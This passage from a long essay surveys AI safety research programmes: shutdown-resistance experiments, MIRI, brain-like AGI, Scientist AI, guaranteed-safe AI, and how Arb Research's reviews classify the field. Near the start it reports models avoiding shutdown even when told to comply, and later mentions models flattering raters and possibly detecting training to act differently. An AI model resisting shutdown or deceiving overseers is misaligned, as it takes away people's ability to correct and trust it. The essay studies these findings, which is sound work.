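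Thorstad examines a similar inference about shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models avoided the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told them to comply, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind later found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to comply.

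Thorstad takes this to show that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, and perhaps that some future ones will. He doesn't think it shows that they would resist a clear request when the alternative to shutdown is a catastrophe, because none of the models faced anything like that. He is right, but the same problem limits reassuring results just as much, since a model's compliance during a maths exercise doesn't show what it would do with more at stake.

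Some ideas from agent foundations are claims about how an agent ought to choose, and an agent that chooses differently doesn't refute them. Causal decision theory, for example, recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and a language model that takes one box refutes it no more than a person who does the same. Experiments can show which theory a model follows, or which one earns more in a given game, but someone still has to argue that earning more is the right standard. Claims about coherence can be either predictions or norms. *Utility Engineering* is evidence for the prediction that capable agents will have transitive preferences, but the cyclic preferences in its smaller models don't count against the norm that such preferences are a mistake.

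Thornley's theorem is a third kind of case because it is conditional. The models that still gave something up to delay their shutdown can't refute it, because they hadn't fully acquired the gap in preferences and nobody knows whether they met the theorem's other conditions. The experiments can test whether training produces agents that satisfy those conditions, and how neutral agents are when they satisfy them only in part. For the four language models in the October 2026 tests, the result was a drop of 5 to 20 percentage points.

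## Experiments on new AI designs

The neural networks in those shutdown experiments learned by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting the weights in small steps to reduce the error. Thornley and colleagues changed only the reward. Other researchers doubt that anyone can make AGI safe with current designs, or that AGI will come from them, but still want evidence from software or experiments.

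Designers can replace one part of an AI system and keep the others. They might change the learning algorithm, the data, the training objective, or the checks that the system's output must pass before it is used. A design can therefore be radical in one respect and ordinary in the rest, as four programmes illustrate.

| Programme | What it would replace | What it would keep |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2017 programme | Gradient descent | The aim of a method that works on many kinds of problem |
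| Steven Byrnes's work on brain-like AGI | Today's networks and the way they learn | Learning from experience, guided by rewards |
| Scientist AI | The form of the training data and the training objective | Neural networks |
| Safeguarded AI | Testing as the main reason to trust an AI's output | Any AI that can produce the output with a proof |

### MIRI's alternative to gradient descent

Gradient descent can find a network that performs well without anyone deciding how the network should work. In its 2018 update, MIRI compared this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who use birth control. MIRI worried that training could likewise produce an AI whose goals differ from the ones its developers trained for. It also thought an AGI built on principles like those behind the AI systems of 2018 would be too opaque to align, even if researchers made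 those systems much more robust.

MIRI wanted a different foundation for optimization (the search for good solutions), one that was transparent from the start and as broadly applicable as gradient descent. It didn't have to be as fast or as easy to use, and MIRI said its algorithms would not be classifying cat pictures soon.

The researchers mostly built software to test their intuitions, along with tools for repeating such tests quickly. They wrote much of the code in Haskell, a functional programming language, in which programs consist mostly of functions that, like mathematical ones, always give the same output for the same input. Each function has a type, which states what kind of data it takes and returns, and the computer rejects a program whose types don't fit together. This suited people who wanted to reason about a system before running it. MIRI also hired Edward Kmett, a prolific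 Haskell developer, and used the announcement to attract other programmers. Kmett's own project, a language for writing complex programs with known properties, was separate from the 2017 programme.

MIRI disclosed two other themes. It was looking for parts of thinking that could be transparent without a return to the hand-written rules of older AI, and it was experimenting with alignment problems it considered deeper than any researchers had previously put into software. It did not release the technical details. The most specific result in the update is a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which asks how an agent can trust successors that reason as it does. Soares said he had stumbled on the solution while working mainly on the new directions. MIRI described the programme as continuous with agent foundations, and told readers that anyone who wasn't excited by logical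 inductors probably wouldn't be excited by this either. Bensinger couldn't place this programme in Shimi's scheme.

MIRI deliberately kept its results secret under a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default". Results stayed inside the institute unless someone made a case for releasing them. MIRI's main worry was that a better understanding of optimization might also help people build more powerful AI. It argued that a discovery like interval arithmetic, which tracks the rounding error in a calculation, would be safe to publish because it makes computers more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory, however, helped people invent machine learning, and MIRI couldn't tell in advance which of the two its own ideas would resemble. It also found that researchers thought more freely when they didn't expect to publish. It accepted that outsiders would have less information for deciding whether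 to join or fund the work, and for correcting it.

At the end of 2019, MIRI reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Part of the reason was that they thought the work was going too slowly to finish before AGI arrived. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to different experiments. MIRI did not become more optimistic about the approaches that were popular elsewhere.

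Soares didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the underlying theory. The answer matters a lot to anyone thinking of trying again. If the execution was bad, the failure is almost no evidence about alternatives to gradient descent. A flawed theory would count against this particular alternative, and sheer difficulty would count against most of them. Outsiders can't work out which it was, because they have never seen the code or the results. Other people can normally check experiments, which is one advantage experiments have over intuition, but MIRI gave that up. The project is still modest evidence that a small, well-funded group can spend more than three years on new foundations without getting close to success.

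### Rats, salt and brain-like AGI

MIRI was trying to build a new kind of AI, while Steven Byrnes is asking what to do if somebody else builds one. His work assumes that developers will one day write learning algorithms similar to those of the human brain. He treats this as a forecast, or at least a possibility to take seriously, and doesn't recommend that they do it.

In a 2022 series of essays on brain-like AGI safety, Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. Most of it by volume, including the cortex, starts out with no useful knowledge and learns during a person's life. A much smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits that make food pleasant and injuries painful and underlie social instincts. These circuits supply the rewards that shape the desires that the larger part learns. Developers of a brain-like AGI could leave most of its knowledge to learning,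 but they would have to write code that does the job of the innate circuits, and that code would strongly influence the system's goals.

It isn't obvious how such code could work. Genes can build a circuit that detects sugar on the tongue, but they can't build one that recognises the thought of a friend getting a new job, because each brain learns its own way of representing friends and jobs. Yet people do feel pleased at the thought, so the innate circuits somehow respond to the content of learned thoughts.

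Byrnes's favourite clue comes from an experiment on rats that Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge published in 2013. A lever would appear, and then the researchers would squirt water far saltier than the sea into the rats' mouths. The rats hated it and learned to shrink away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to give the rats a severe salt deficiency, which they had never experienced. The next time the lever appeared, the rats went up to it and sniffed and nibbled it, although they had not yet tasted salt while deficient.

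A simple reinforcement learner couldn't do this. It would have stored a low value for the lever and kept avoiding it until a new, pleasant taste of salt changed that value. On Byrnes's account, the learned part of the rat's brain predicts that the lever means salt. A second learned component, trained on real tastes, detects from activity in the rest of the brain when salt is on the way and signals the innate circuits. These circuits combine the signal with the state of the body and make the lever attractive.

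If that's right, the developers of a brain-like AGI could similarly train detectors to recognise certain things in the system's plans, such as a person getting hurt, and write a reward rule that depends on the detectors' output. But a detector trained on ordinary situations could misfire on the strange plans of a very capable system. Byrnes has therefore spent much of his time studying how human social instincts work, since they are a case where innate circuits produce some concern for others in most people.

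Byrnes's evidence comes from experiments that other people ran on animals. Applying it to AI takes two steps, either of which can fail on its own. Byrnes may be wrong about the rats, whose behaviour researchers also try to explain with other theories of motivation, and a better neuroscience experiment could show this. Even if he is right about rats, AGI may work nothing like a brain, and no experiment on a rat could reveal that.

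The second failure would be less serious than it might seem, because a brain-like AGI wouldn't be different in every way. It would still learn from rewards, so its developers would have to turn what people want into something a computer can calculate, a problem Christiano described in 2016. Researchers can already train detectors on the inner workings of a language model, so someone who expects AGI to be a scaled-up transformer could borrow the idea about detectors and ignore the rest of the theory.

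### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to keep neural networks but train them to do something different. His *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* attributes much of the misbehaviour of current systems to two stages of their training. The systems first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and they pick up those goals along with the patterns in the text. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for getting results, including the approval of human raters, whom they can flatter or deceive.

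His alternative is Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* describes it as the main project of LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out Scientist AI's central component, a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement *y* is true given some context *x*. The target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from a fixed set of initial probabilities and updating them on all the training data.

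To stop the predictor from simply imitating people, the developers would first rewrite the data. If a maker stated that its product is safe, they would record "the maker said that the product is safe", with the source and date, which is true whether or not the product is safe. "The product is safe" would become a separate statement, whose truth the predictor has to estimate.

Suppose that half of all such products are safe, and that makers call 95% of the safe products and 80% of the unsafe ones safe. A system that imitates makers will call products safe 87.5% of the time. A predictor that has read a maker's assurance should put the probability of safety at 0.475/0.875, or about 54%, because makers also call most unsafe products safe.

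The predictor can answer directly or use a second component, the Explainer, which generates statements that might help, somewhat like the steps in a chain of thought. The predictor also assigns a probability to each statement. The statements are in ordinary language, so people can read them. Bengio and colleagues think this solves part of the ELK problem, but concede that a network might have beliefs that are never expressed in words.

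The other major change is a rule that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. Training must not favour one predictor over another because of what happens after people use its answers. For example, a forecast of a bank run can cause one. If developers rewarded a predictor for forecasts that came true after publication, it could score well by predicting bank runs that its own forecasts caused. Scientist AI would learn only from a fixed dataset. Developers could add later events to the dataset as ordinary records for a future training run, but they could not choose between versions of the predictor based on the effects of their answers.

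That last condition may be hard for a working organisation to meet. Someone who sells a predictor will want to keep the versions that customers found useful and drop the ones that caused trouble, which is selection by consequences even if a manager does it rather than an algorithm.

Separate code decides what to do with the predictor's answers, and a guardrail can withhold an answer. People first specify a harmful event. The predictor estimates how likely the event is if the system gives the answer and if it doesn't, and the guardrail compares the log-odds (the logarithm of the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) in the two cases. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would withhold an answer that raised a risk from 0.1% to 0.2%, because the log-odds would rise by about 0.69. But it would allow an answer that raised a risk from 50% to 50.1%, because the log-odds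 would rise by only 0.004. Many answers that are each allowed could together cause a disaster, and Bengio and colleagues have to assume or check separately that they don't.

### What supports the safety claim

Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous predictor as one that would raise the risk of the harmful event too far even with the guardrail in place. They prove a bound on the chance that training produces one:

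P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

To define *R*, they sort all the predictors that random starting weights could give into groups with similar training error. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

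The proof is short, but its usefulness depends almost entirely on whether *R* and *C* are small, which nobody can calculate directly. The case for a small *R* is that serious harm takes many mistakes that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 crucial turns in conversations with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

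But assuming independence is unreliable here, because all of a network's answers come from the same weights. A network that had failed to learn what slow manipulation looks like, despite having enough data to learn it, could misjudge all 10,000 turns for that one reason. This could happen even if the predictor had no hidden goal and training didn't reward harm. The same worry applies to *C*. Consequence invariance removes one reason for training to favour dangerous predictors, but a blind spot that many networks share could be another.

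Researchers can partly test this. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar errors. If the search found many, *R* would not be small. The search might miss dangerous predictors, though, so finding none would be only weak evidence that *R* is small. Random networks also almost never have a low error, so it would be hard to collect a fair sample of the low-error networks, which matter most.

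None of this has been tested yet. The July 2026 version of the proposal lists what rewriting the data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm, and it leaves empirical tests to future work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise proposes experiments but reports no results.

The one experiment in LawZero's *Research* is on existing language models. Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed the internal values of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models while the models processed a chosen sentence. The researchers either switched off some of the values, as developers sometimes do during training, or added random noise. The models could identify the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart. A model with this ability might detect when it is in training and behave differently then. That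 possibility is a reason to want something like Scientist AI, but the experiment isn't evidence that Scientist AI would work.

More tests should come soon. LawZero (2026) reports that NVIDIA donated computing in July 2026 to train and evaluate the core components at scale, and that Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million in September. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

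Those products may look less like a new kind of AI than the theory does. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that attaches to other companies' models, and that it might eventually have a completely new model. Such a guardrail would be useful only while companies keep building AI by current methods. Scientist AI therefore has a new training objective but a conventional network, and at least at first it depends on the systems it was supposed to replace.

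### Guaranteed-safe AI

The programmes described so far all concern what goes on inside the AI. In 2024, David Dalrymple (known as davidad), Bengio and others proposed what they called guaranteed-safe AI, which places few requirements on the AI's internals. It needs a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world (a world model), a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier to check a proof that the AI's output will meet the specification if the world model is right.

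A water tank makes a small example. It holds 100 litres, and an AI has to write the program that controls its pump.

- *World model.* In any minute when the pump is on, it adds between 9 and 11 litres. When it is off, it adds nothing. People may draw water at any time. The sensor reading is always within 3 litres of the true level.
- *Specification.* The tank never holds more than 100 litres.
- *Output.* The AI proposes to check the sensor once a minute and run the pump for the next minute only if the reading is below 85 litres.
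- *Proof.* If the reading is below 85, the true level is below 88, so after a minute of pumping it is below 99. If the pump is off, the level can't rise. A tank that starts with 100 litres or less therefore never overflows.

The verifier checks each step of the proof and accepts it. If the AI had chosen 90 litres instead of 85, the true level could have been just under 93 when the pump came on and almost 104 a minute later. There would have been no valid proof, so the verifier would have rejected any proof the AI offered.

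No amount of testing could give the same assurance, because the proof covers every pattern of water use for as long as the tank exists. The verifier is also design-neutral, since the proof holds whether the AI is a transformer or a brain-like system, and even if it is deceptive. But the assurance is only as good as the world model. If the model omits rain that gets in through a hole in the lid, the tank may overflow even though the proof is flawless. An engineer can probably think of everything that adds water to a tank, but nobody knows how to write a world model that includes everything important for an AI that gives medical advice or runs a company. Most of the disagreement about guaranteed-safe AI is over how close people can get to writing one.

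The largest attempt to build the tools is a £59 million programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, first directed by Dalrymple. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes Technical Area 1 as a shared language and platform for writing world models and specifications and checking proofs. Much of the early work was abstract mathematics. One grant listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* is for a unified semantics based on profunctors, which come from category theory, a very general branch of algebra. The machine learning was in Technical Area 2. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) offered £18 million in June 2025 for a single team to lead Technical Area 2's next phase.

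Within months, in late 2025, ARIA moved away from Technical Area 2 and expanded Technical Area 1, according to a later update in its *Safeguarded AI*. Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director. Ammann says in *Safeguarded AI* that the original aim was to show that leading AI systems could be economically useful in safety-critical fields. The programme now focuses on applying its tools, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics.

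One reason ARIA (2025) gave was that if AI is going to change society sooner than people expected, the programme has to have an effect sooner, and researchers in information technology find out quickly whether something works. MIRI had given up on its own programme partly because it also thought time was short. ARIA could move to a field with a better record, since an American military research programme called HACMS had shown a decade earlier that software with machine-checked proofs can be very hard to attack. In its best-known test, hackers who already had access to one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer tried for weeks to take over the rest and failed.

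Proofs like that used to take experts years to write. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help write them for software and hardware in everyday use. ARIA says the targets range from code on millions of Android devices to systems for containing AI agents. An ordinary language model can write these proofs because the verifier will reject any that contain a mistake. The programme has ended up close to current techniques, using today's AI to write proofs rather than building a new kind of AI.

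A good world model is also easiest to write for software, because a program runs on a machine that people designed, according to rules they wrote down. Even so, attackers sometimes find physical effects that the rules leave out. If the eight projects succeed, they will show that AI can supply proofs for large, practical systems and that people can specify what they want from such systems precisely enough. They will show much less about whether anyone can write an adequate world model for a hospital or a power grid.

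## What the merged labels do to maps of the field

A survey of the field has to put a programme like ARIA's under some heading, and readers draw conclusions from the heading. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which classifies ARC's heuristic explanations as theory, is a good case to work through because it is large and careful, and its data are public.

The review doesn't use the merged labels as headings, but readers can still interpret its headings through them. Someone looking for "foundational and mathematical" research will probably start with the heading "Theory" and may assume everything else is prosaic and empirical.

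### How Arb Research made the review

The 2025 review is the third in an annual series and covers the year to 30 November 2025. According to its *Methodology* page, the reviewers collected more than 3,000 links. They looked for preprints that mentioned "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, and posts about AI on two discussion sites. Language models sorted the links first, then people went through them by hand, and about 800 ended up in the review. The reviewers also asked an AI to improve their categories by starting from the papers and grouping upwards, but the results weren't very good.

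The reviewers call their review shallow because they aren't specialists in most of the topics and spent only about two hours on each entry. Ten friends commented on the draft, and then the reviewers asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best. Some mistakes remained. A reader at one of the companies in the review pointed out that three titles under the company's entry didn't seem to exist, although the links were correct.

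Each entry describes an agenda. The reviewers explain that what makes something an agenda can be similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". So the entries already mix several criteria before anyone groups them under headings, of which there are eight at the top level:

- *Labs* lists the companies that build AI.
- *Black-box safety* is about understanding and controlling how current models behave.
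- *White-box safety* is interpretability.
- *Safety by construction* is for approaches that try to give assurances about a system's outputs.
- *Make AI solve it* is about using AI to supervise or explain other AI.
- *Theory* is for building a scientific understanding of "current and future AI systems".
- *Multi-agent first* starts from groups of AIs and people instead of a single AI.
- *Evals* is about measuring what models can do and tend to do.

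"Theory" comes closest to naming a method, but its description explicitly includes current AI. None of the headings sorts agendas by the kind of AI their researchers expect.

Each entry also has a tag listing standard alignment problems that the agenda might help with, and two tags, approach and target case, from a grid by the researcher Richard Ngo. The approach is "engineering" for adjusting systems by their outputs, "behavioural" for studying how outputs depend on inputs, "cognitive" for studying the algorithms inside, and "maths/philosophy" for supplying concepts to the other three. The target case is the level of difficulty the agenda is meant for. In the optimistic case, for example, a model's written reasoning is honest and deception is hard to learn. In the worst case, AI systems seek power and hide messages in ordinary text.

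No tag records which architecture the research assumes, and readers can't infer it from the other tags. Arb Research tags reverse engineering, agent foundations and brain-like AGI safety all as "cognitive" and "worst-case", but reverse engineering studies today's neural networks, while brain-like AGI safety concerns a design that nobody has built.

### What sits under "Theory"

The heading covers nine agendas with 65 outputs. The approach tags in the table are the reviewers' own, and the last column is a judgement based on how they describe each agenda. Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

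| Agenda | Outputs | Approach tag | Assumption about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 10 | Cognitive | Design-neutral: wants results that don't depend on what an agent is made of |
| Tiling agents | 4 | Cognitive | Design-neutral: concerns any agent that can modify itself |
| High-actuation spaces | 7 | Maths/philosophy | Design-neutral: wants ways to infer an AI's goals that would survive a change of hardware |
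| Asymptotic guarantees | 4 | Cognitive | Current techniques: asks what training guarantees with enough data, time and network capacity |
| Heuristic explanations | 5 | Cognitive and maths/philosophy | Current techniques: explains neural networks |
| Behaviour alignment theory | 10 | Maths/philosophy | Design-neutral: uses formal models to predict what AGI will do |
| Other corrigibility | 9 | Varies | Current techniques: expects companies to build AGI in roughly the way they build AI now |
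| Natural abstractions | 10 | Cognitive | Design-neutral: asks how any mind forms concepts |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 6 | Cognitive | Design-neutral: wants one theory for people and AIs |

Going by the tags, this heading does not cover only mathematics. Two agendas, with 17 outputs, have "maths/philosophy" as their only approach, and heuristic explanations has it as one of two. Five agendas, with 34 outputs, are tagged only "cognitive". One of these is agent foundations, whose outputs include Altair's *Agent foundations*, with a subtitle that says the field is not really mathematics. The "maths/philosophy" tag doesn't identify theorems either. It means supplying concepts, so it could fit an informal essay, and asymptotic guarantees, an agenda for proving things, doesn't have it.

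Three of the nine agendas are about AI built by roughly current techniques, and they account for 18 outputs, more than a quarter of the total. The other six, with 47 outputs, look design-neutral. None of the nine starts from a particular new design.

Some of these judgements could go the other way. Researchers in agent foundations hope to design safe architectures eventually, and those on the learning-theoretic agenda want to specify a training setup that would produce aligned AGI. If both count as bets on new designs, the split becomes 18 outputs for current techniques, 16 for new designs and 31 for neither. Work on asymptotic guarantees draws partly on the theory of debate, which would apply to debaters of any design. Without its four outputs, the group for current techniques shrinks to 14, still more than a fifth of the total.

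Counting outputs is also imprecise. The review's *Theory* page counts seven "papers" for high-actuation spaces, but one of them is a website. Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* appears under both behaviour alignment theory and other corrigibility, so the heading has at most 64 separate works. The table therefore counts that paper once as design-neutral and once as about current techniques, although its theorem doesn't depend on how the agent is built. The table also treats behaviour alignment theory as design-neutral, although two of its outputs have "LLM" (large language model) in the title. Classifying each work separately would be more reliable, but someone would have to read them all.

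### What sits elsewhere

Arb Research's "Theory" category doesn't cover foundational work in every sense, because it leaves out research on new designs. That research is under "Safety by construction", which includes guaranteed-safe AI (five outputs), Scientist AI (two) and brain-like AGI safety (six). Together they make up only 13 of about 800 links.

Even 13 outputs is probably too many. Going by their titles, three of the outputs under guaranteed-safe AI are about language-model agents or using AI to write verified code. One of the two under Scientist AI is about "AI Scientist Systems", which automate research and have little in common with Bengio's proposal except the name. None of the remaining nine outputs has a title that suggests an experiment.

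This could mean that almost nobody ran experiments on new designs that year. But the reviewers would have missed many such experiments anyway, because they use only public information and, as they admit, mostly capture research that is already easy to write a paper about. An outsider following the same rules could have recorded little more than that MIRI's 2017 programme existed.

The headings have also changed in a way that makes new designs harder to find. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) had a heading called "Safety by design", which it explained as "figuring out how to avoid using deep learning". The only full entry under it was for Conjecture, a company that wanted to build AI from understandable programs that partly imitate human reasoning. The heading was gone a year later, and the similarly named "Safety by construction" groups agendas by the assurance they are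 meant to provide, so a reader can no longer look up alternatives to deep learning in one place.

A lot of mathematical work is also listed outside "Theory". Simplex, the group behind the research on belief states, appears under white-box safety because it studies what trained networks represent. Prover-estimator debate, whose main result is a theorem, appears under both "Make AI solve it" and black-box safety.

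The experiments on ideas from agent foundations are just as scattered. The review lists the study of language models' utilities by Mazeika and colleagues under "model psychology", a branch of black-box safety, and the dataset of Newcomb questions under tools for aligning multiple AIs. Someone who read only the agent foundations entry could easily conclude that nobody tests the field's ideas.

### ARC in three editions

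The Alignment Research Center's theory work stayed under the same main heading over time while its subject became clearer. The 2023 edition listed it under "Theory", in a subsection on how AI systems understand the world and how to get them to report what they know. The entry was about extracting an AI's hidden knowledge and reported no public results for that year.

The 2024 edition kept the agenda in the same subsection but summarised it as "mech interp [mechanistic interpretability] plus formal verification". The outputs now included Wu and Hilton's work on rare events in language models. In 2025 the reviewers renamed the agenda "heuristic explanations" and moved it out of the subsection, directly under "Theory". The new name was part of a general decision to organise agendas less around charismatic people and more around types of solution.

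By then ARC's entry began with neural networks and stated the group's goal of matching sampling. The reviewers could reasonably have put it with interpretability, as they did Simplex. Both groups use mathematics to study trained networks, and in 2024 both had the approach tags "cognitive" and "maths/philosophy". But ARC was listed under "Theory" and Simplex under "Understand existing models", so a reader who knew only the headings would think the two groups disagreed about what kind of AI matters.

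Guaranteed-safe AI moved much more between categories. In 2023 the reviewers listed its forerunners under "Theory", among what they called "galaxy-brained end-to-end solutions". They listed it under "Control the thing" in 2024 and "Safety by construction" in 2025. The research changed over those years, but the basic idea of checking an AI's output against a formal specification did not, so the moves reflect a change in how the reviewers divided up the field.

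### Beliefs read off from a method

The 2023 edition had an entry called "Prosaic alignment / alignment by default". It covered ways of nudging a model by training on its outputs, for example with human ratings. This made "prosaic" the name of a narrow method that excluded interpretability research on the same models and ARC's theoretical research.

The reviewer who wrote that edition preferred "blind output alignment" but thought "prosaic alignment" was too well established. The 2024 edition replaced "prosaic alignment" with "iterative alignment", on the grounds that a label should be acceptable to the people it covers. In 2025 the old term appeared only as a cross-reference.

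The 2023 entry also listed beliefs that the reviewer supposed people who used these methods held: that AI would develop smoothly, that deception was hard for a model without practice, and that alignment was a superficial feature of a model. The reviewer called these assumptions "imputed" and said that none of the people and companies named in the entry seemed to have stated them. The 2024 list kept the word "imputed". Arb Research's 2025 review omits it and presents the list, in quotation marks, as the "general theory of change". The list now starts with the belief that language models don't seem very dangerous and might scale to AGI.

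The belief that language models might scale to AGI is close to Christiano's definition of prosaic AGI, and many people who train models on human ratings probably hold it. The other beliefs are about how hard alignment is, and they don't follow from the first. Someone can use human ratings as the best tool available this year, or as one of several safeguards, and still worry a lot about deception. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, for example, is listed under iterative alignment and also under debate, which the reviewers tag "worst-case". The list of beliefs can't describe Shah's views in one entry and not in the other.

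### Changes in the headings and changes in the field

Changes to the categories between editions can also make theory appear to be in decline. By the same kind of count, "Theory" had fourteen full entries in 2024 and nine in 2025, but three of the fourteen were about cooperation, which has a new top-level heading in the 2025 review. One entry there, "Theory for aligning multiple AIs", has 12 outputs, more than any agenda under "Theory". The reviewers also split and merged other agendas, and *Methodology* warns that the categories are specific to one year.

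The heading also gained research on current techniques. Asymptotic guarantees, which the UK's AI Security Institute funds, has an entry in 2025 but had none under "Theory" in 2024. MIRI, where agent foundations began, had become a policy organisation by the end of 2024. If agent foundations shrinks while proofs about trained systems become more common, a single label for both will hide one of the changes or make it look like the other. The reviews' headings can't show whether this has happened, and the reviews don't contain enough comparable figures to establish it.

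The same caution applies to totals for the whole field. The reviews had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The reviewers say the number rose because they looked harder and because the field grew, by their estimate about 20% a year. Growth alone would have raised the count from 300 to about 360, so most of the jump to 800 probably came from the search.

The staff estimates are even harder to compare. For the agenda once called prosaic alignment, the reviewers estimated about 1,000 full-time workers in 2023, over 1,000 in 2024, and over 500 "in some sense" in 2025. They give no reason for the lower number. It seems more likely that they changed whom they counted than that half the people left while the companies were growing fast.

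### Who counts as working on alignment

The choice of category had an even bigger effect on a headcount in 2026. Two people who work in AI safety warned in a post that almost nobody in the field works on alignment, by which they meant making sure that superintelligent AI shares human values or follows human instructions. That definition excluded most of the research in the shallow reviews, such as evaluations, demonstrations of misbehaviour, and control, which means getting useful work out of an AI that might be hostile. Among the few things they counted were ARC's theory and Google DeepMind's research on debate. They added that they weren't necessarily criticising anyone and that neither of them worked on alignment in this sense.

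Christiano replied that probably a few hundred people work directly on alignment, which he granted was fewer than many would expect but far from nobody. His count included research on supervising AI, on how training generalises, and on the internals of current models. He agreed that people underrate methods that could scale indefinitely, but thought it was a stretch to say that more incremental research isn't alignment research at all.

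Another commenter asked what rule would include ARC's ambitious and speculative interpretability but exclude interpretability that builds on current methods. It looked to this commenter as if any contact with leading models disqualified a person. Someone else didn't see why debate was on the list, since it is a way of generating rewards for training and clearly wouldn't scale indefinitely. A third suggested calling much of the excluded research "meta-alignment", because the people doing it hope it will help with alignment later but have no specific plan for solving the problem.

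The authors then changed the title, calling the original unnecessarily provocative, and conceded that people could debate where to draw the line. They had tried to count research that aims directly at superintelligence, which is reasonable but isn't the same as counting theorists or people who doubt current techniques. ARC wants to apply its theory to neural networks, and debate is a way of training them, so both are prosaic in Christiano's original sense, as is much of the research the authors left out.

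The 2025 staff estimates show how much a count of researchers in each camp can vary. The estimates for agendas under "Theory" total 14 to 73 full-time workers, excluding agent foundations, which has no estimate, and without correcting for people counted more than once. Three agendas about current techniques account for 7 to 30 of those workers. These people would count as "foundational" if classified by heading and should also count as "prosaic" if classified by what they assume about AI, but the merged labels would put them in only one camp.

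A commenter in the same discussion mistook theory for a bet on new designs. The commenter wrote that theoretical alignment research was in a slump because it was hard to see how it fitted in with language models. Five years earlier, the commenter said, people had assumed that AGI would require fundamental insights into intelligence, and this had turned out to be wrong. Developers had succeeded by trial and error, so the commenter concluded that alignment researchers should work that way too.

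One reply pointed out it was fairly clear how ARC's theory fits in, since ARC would simply apply its methods to language models. Christiano also disputed the history. He quoted his 2016 essay on prosaic AGI and said that many theoretical alignment researchers had long believed language models could scale to AGI.

The commenter's argument does apply to theory that is useful only as a guide to building a new kind of AI, since such theory loses much of its value when developers reach AGI without it. But under the broader reading of the 2025 list, at most 16 of the 65 outputs under "Theory" belong to agendas with that aim, and even those agendas might produce results that apply to existing systems. The success of language models doesn't make the other 49 less relevant, and it makes the 18 about current techniques more relevant.

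### Looking things up and choosing what to work on

The reviewers have a good defence against much of this. *Methodology* explains that people and research can appear in several places, so the review is "not a dumb partition". For example, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* appears under "Theory", "Make AI solve it" and black-box safety. Entries also link to related ones, such as the link from heuristic explanations to guaranteed-safe AI.

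They also acknowledge weaknesses in their scheme. In the 2024 edition they noted that a lot of the most interesting research had ended up under "Miscellaneous", and concluded that either their categories or the idea of arranging the field as a tree might be wrong. In 2025 they wrote that their section on interpretability wasn't very clean conceptually.

Maps of the field mainly help people look things up, and the headings hardly matter for that. Anyone who searches for ARC will find the agenda, its critics and its papers, whatever headings they are under. Listing a paper three times makes it easier to find, but anyone who adds up the entries will count some papers more than once.

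But the reviewers also want to help new researchers find their way around the field, and in 2024 they hoped to show funders what was already funded. Newcomers and funders have to choose between agendas, so a heading could mislead them if they mistake which criterion it uses. The nearest documented case is Shimi's former belief that alignment research required very advanced mathematics, which came from reading MIRI's work, not from a survey. The following examples are hypothetical.

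A student who is good at complexity theory might read only the "Theory" section and never discover prover-estimator debate. Another student, convinced that transformers will lead to AGI, might skip "Theory" and miss ARC, which is trying to explain the kind of system that student expects.

A funder who wanted a hedge in case current techniques never lead to AGI might spread some money evenly across the outputs under "Theory". More than a quarter of it would go to research on current techniques, and none to an agenda that starts from a particular alternative to them. "Safety by construction" would be a better place to look, but the funder would still have to read the entries, because some of them are about language models. Arb Research publishes its list as a spreadsheet, so the funder could add a column for what each agenda assumes about AI and sort by that.

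## Classification schemes that keep the two questions apart

Several people have proposed schemes for sorting safety research, and an easy way to compare them is to put the same five pieces of work through each:

- *Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)* trains a model to give answers that people rate highly.
- *Rare-output estimation* is Wu and Hilton's work on how often a transformer produces outputs that random sampling would almost never catch.
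- *Preference tests* are the forced choices that Mazeika and colleagues gave to language models.
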